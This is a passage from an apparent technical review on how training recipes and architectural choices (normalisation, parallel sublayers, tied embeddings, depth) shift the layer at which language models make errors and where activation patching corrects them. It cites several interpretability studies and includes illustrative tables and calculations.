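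The most striking drop probably reflects a change in which name the model prefers. When Qwen3-0.6B was asked directly who would leave, its accuracy after tuning fell from 71 to 25 per cent on sentences like the one with "promised", but rose from 38 to 58 per cent on sentences like the one with "told". The base version chose the first name about two thirds of the time, whatever the verb, and the tuned version chose the second name about as often.

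The researchers also patched states from other sentences into failing ones. In the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, patching helped most at layers 18 to 20, near the layer where the probe did best. In the tuned version, it helped most at layer 26, ten layers after the probe's best layer. The architecture and the sentences stayed the same, so this shift of six to eight layers is some of the most direct evidence that training can change where an intervention corrects an error.

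The comparison still covers only one pair of models, because the researchers patched Qwen3-14B only after tuning and Llama-3.2-1B only before. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B also failed on only 7 of the 24 "promised" sentences when asked directly, compared with 18 for the tuned version. If the patching results count only failures, the earlier peak is based on very few sentences.

### From writing in order to filling in blanks

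Training can also turn an ordinary language model into a *masked diffusion model*, which fills in blanks in a text over several passes, using the words on both sides of each blank. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two such models with the ordinary models they came from. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the right answer, kept the 1,000 strongest connections, and calculated the average layer of the components they linked, weighted by contribution.

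| Task | Qwen2.5-7B → Dream | LLaMA-2-7B → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Choosing a later year | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Arithmetic puzzle (Countdown) | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, so each step depends on what comes later. After training, the average layer was almost 12 layers earlier in both pairs, whereas the two original models differed by less than one layer. On the name task, which needs only the preceding text, the average moved slightly later. So the effect of training on depth depended strongly on the task and was similar in both model families.

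Kong and colleagues caution that the objective, the training data and the way the model produces text all changed together. The new models can also attend to later words, which some would count as a change of architecture even though the weight matrices keep their shape. The analysis covers only problems that both models in a pair solved, about a fifth of the Countdown problems, so it doesn't show that errors moved.

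### What the architecture could change

Normalisation is a plausible architectural cause. Most current models, including Llama 3, normalise only the input to each sublayer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, compared this with two alternatives, where F is a sublayer:

- input only: h + F(norm(h))
- after the sum: norm(h + F(h))
- input and output: h + norm(F(norm(h)))

In models of 400 million to 3.2 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens with five seeds, the variance of the residual stream grew roughly exponentially with depth when only each sublayer's input was normalised, and roughly linearly when both input and output were. It stayed almost constant when normalisation came after the residual sum.

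A simple calculation shows why this could move an error to a different layer. Suppose the variance starts at 1 and an early layer adds 6 logits in favour of the right token. If every layer adds 1 to the variance, it reaches 33 after 32 layers. The final normalisation then divides by about 5.7, which reduces the early contribution to about 1 logit. If the variance instead grows by 20 per cent per layer, the divisor is about 18 and the contribution falls to about 0.3 logits. Late layers could then more easily reverse an early lead, and a lens would show the right token's lead shrinking with depth.

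Growth of this kind may also make late layers less active. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier findings that this growth pushes deep layers towards passing their input on unchanged. In *SiameseNorm* (2026), removing a layer harmed a model with a different normalisation scheme more than it harmed one that normalised only the input. Training also matters. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that models make more use of their depth if they gain layers during training.

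Normalisation doesn't neatly explain the two patterns that Labiosa and colleagues found for misspelled problems. Gemma-2-9B, which normalises both the input and output of each sublayer, absorbed part of the damage, while in Llama the damage built up. But Phi-3.5-mini also absorbed damage, even though it normalises only the input, as Llama does. An early difference between two runs should also fade as the residual stream grows, provided that later layers add the same vectors to both. In Llama the difference grew, so later layers must have added different vectors.

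Running attention and the MLP in parallel could move an error by a layer. Busigin and Pinter found that in Llama-2-7B, attention fetches the first piece of a split word and the MLP in the same layer combines it with the last piece. In a parallel model such as Pythia, the MLP doesn't receive the output of the same layer's attention, so the second step can't happen until the next layer. In Pythia-1B, one layer is 6 per cent of the depth. The arrangement also affects patching, because replacing the attention output changes the input to the same layer's MLP only in a sequential model. But it can't explain every difference, because GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B are both parallel, and Halawi and colleagues found that removing late attention helped only GPT-J.

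Sharing the input and output matrices mainly affects the early layers. Lopardo and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared matrix and one with separate matrices. After a linear alignment, the shared matrix resembled the other model's output matrix (average cosine 0.72) more than its input matrix (0.53). The early layers of the sharing model therefore receive vectors better suited to scoring the next word than to representing the current one, which might make it harder to assemble words from pieces. A tuned lens fitted to the input vectors was 9.2 bits from the final prediction in the sharing model and 7.0 bits in the other, and the gap between the models narrowed with depth. The two models were also trained on different versions of the data.

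Using the same matrix for input and output embeddings can change what the logit lens shows, even if the computation is the same. At the start of the model, the lens compares a token's vector with every row of the matrix it came from, so the token itself tends to score highly. This could explain why the lens mostly shows the input token in some models, but GPT-2 also shares its matrix, and its middle layers almost never resemble the input.

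Gemma-4 E4B, unusually, gives each layer its own extra embedding of the token. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may keep its middle layers compatible with the unembedding. Their evidence is that the lens and the probe were both 60 per cent accurate in the base model. However, the probe averaged only 57 per cent over three seeds, and guessing would give 50, so the two methods may just have failed to the same extent.

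The effect of depth is hard to isolate because larger models in a family are usually wider as well as deeper. For example, the stronger build-up of damage in the larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models could come from either depth or width. Depth can also affect how spread out an error looks. If a loss of 4 logits is spread evenly over all layers, each layer contributes 0.25 logits in a 16-layer model but only 0.06 in a 64-layer model. Restoring one layer's contribution would therefore recover only a quarter as much in the deeper model, although the loss is spread evenly in both.

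### What a difference under one architecture implies

Suppose we train architectures A and B with two recipes each, and the table gives the relative depth at which the same error arises.

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 40% | 60% |
| Architecture B | 40% | 40% |

Training moved the error in A but not in B, so someone who studied only B would miss the effect of training. Architecture also matters, because A and B differ by 20 points under recipe 2, but someone who studied only A couldn't see that. If one developer had released A with recipe 2 and another had released B with recipe 1, the 20-point difference between their models would depend on both architecture and recipe.

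Real models show this kind of interaction. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used several training methods to give models known behaviours, then measured how well interpretability tools could detect those behaviours. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but replacing the OLMo base model with Gemma sometimes changed which training method produced the most interpretable model.

The results from Zhou, Deng, and Lu and colleagues therefore show that training can be enough to change how a model divides a computation between layers, or where a patch works best. They don't show that training caused the differences between Llama, Mistral and Qwen, or that architecture played no part. To find out, researchers would have to train at least two architectures with at least two recipes each, using the same tokeniser throughout and several seeds for each combination, and then locate the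 same errors in all the models. None of these studies did that, but Kim and colleagues' models show that the architecture comparison is feasible at up to 3.2 billion parameters.
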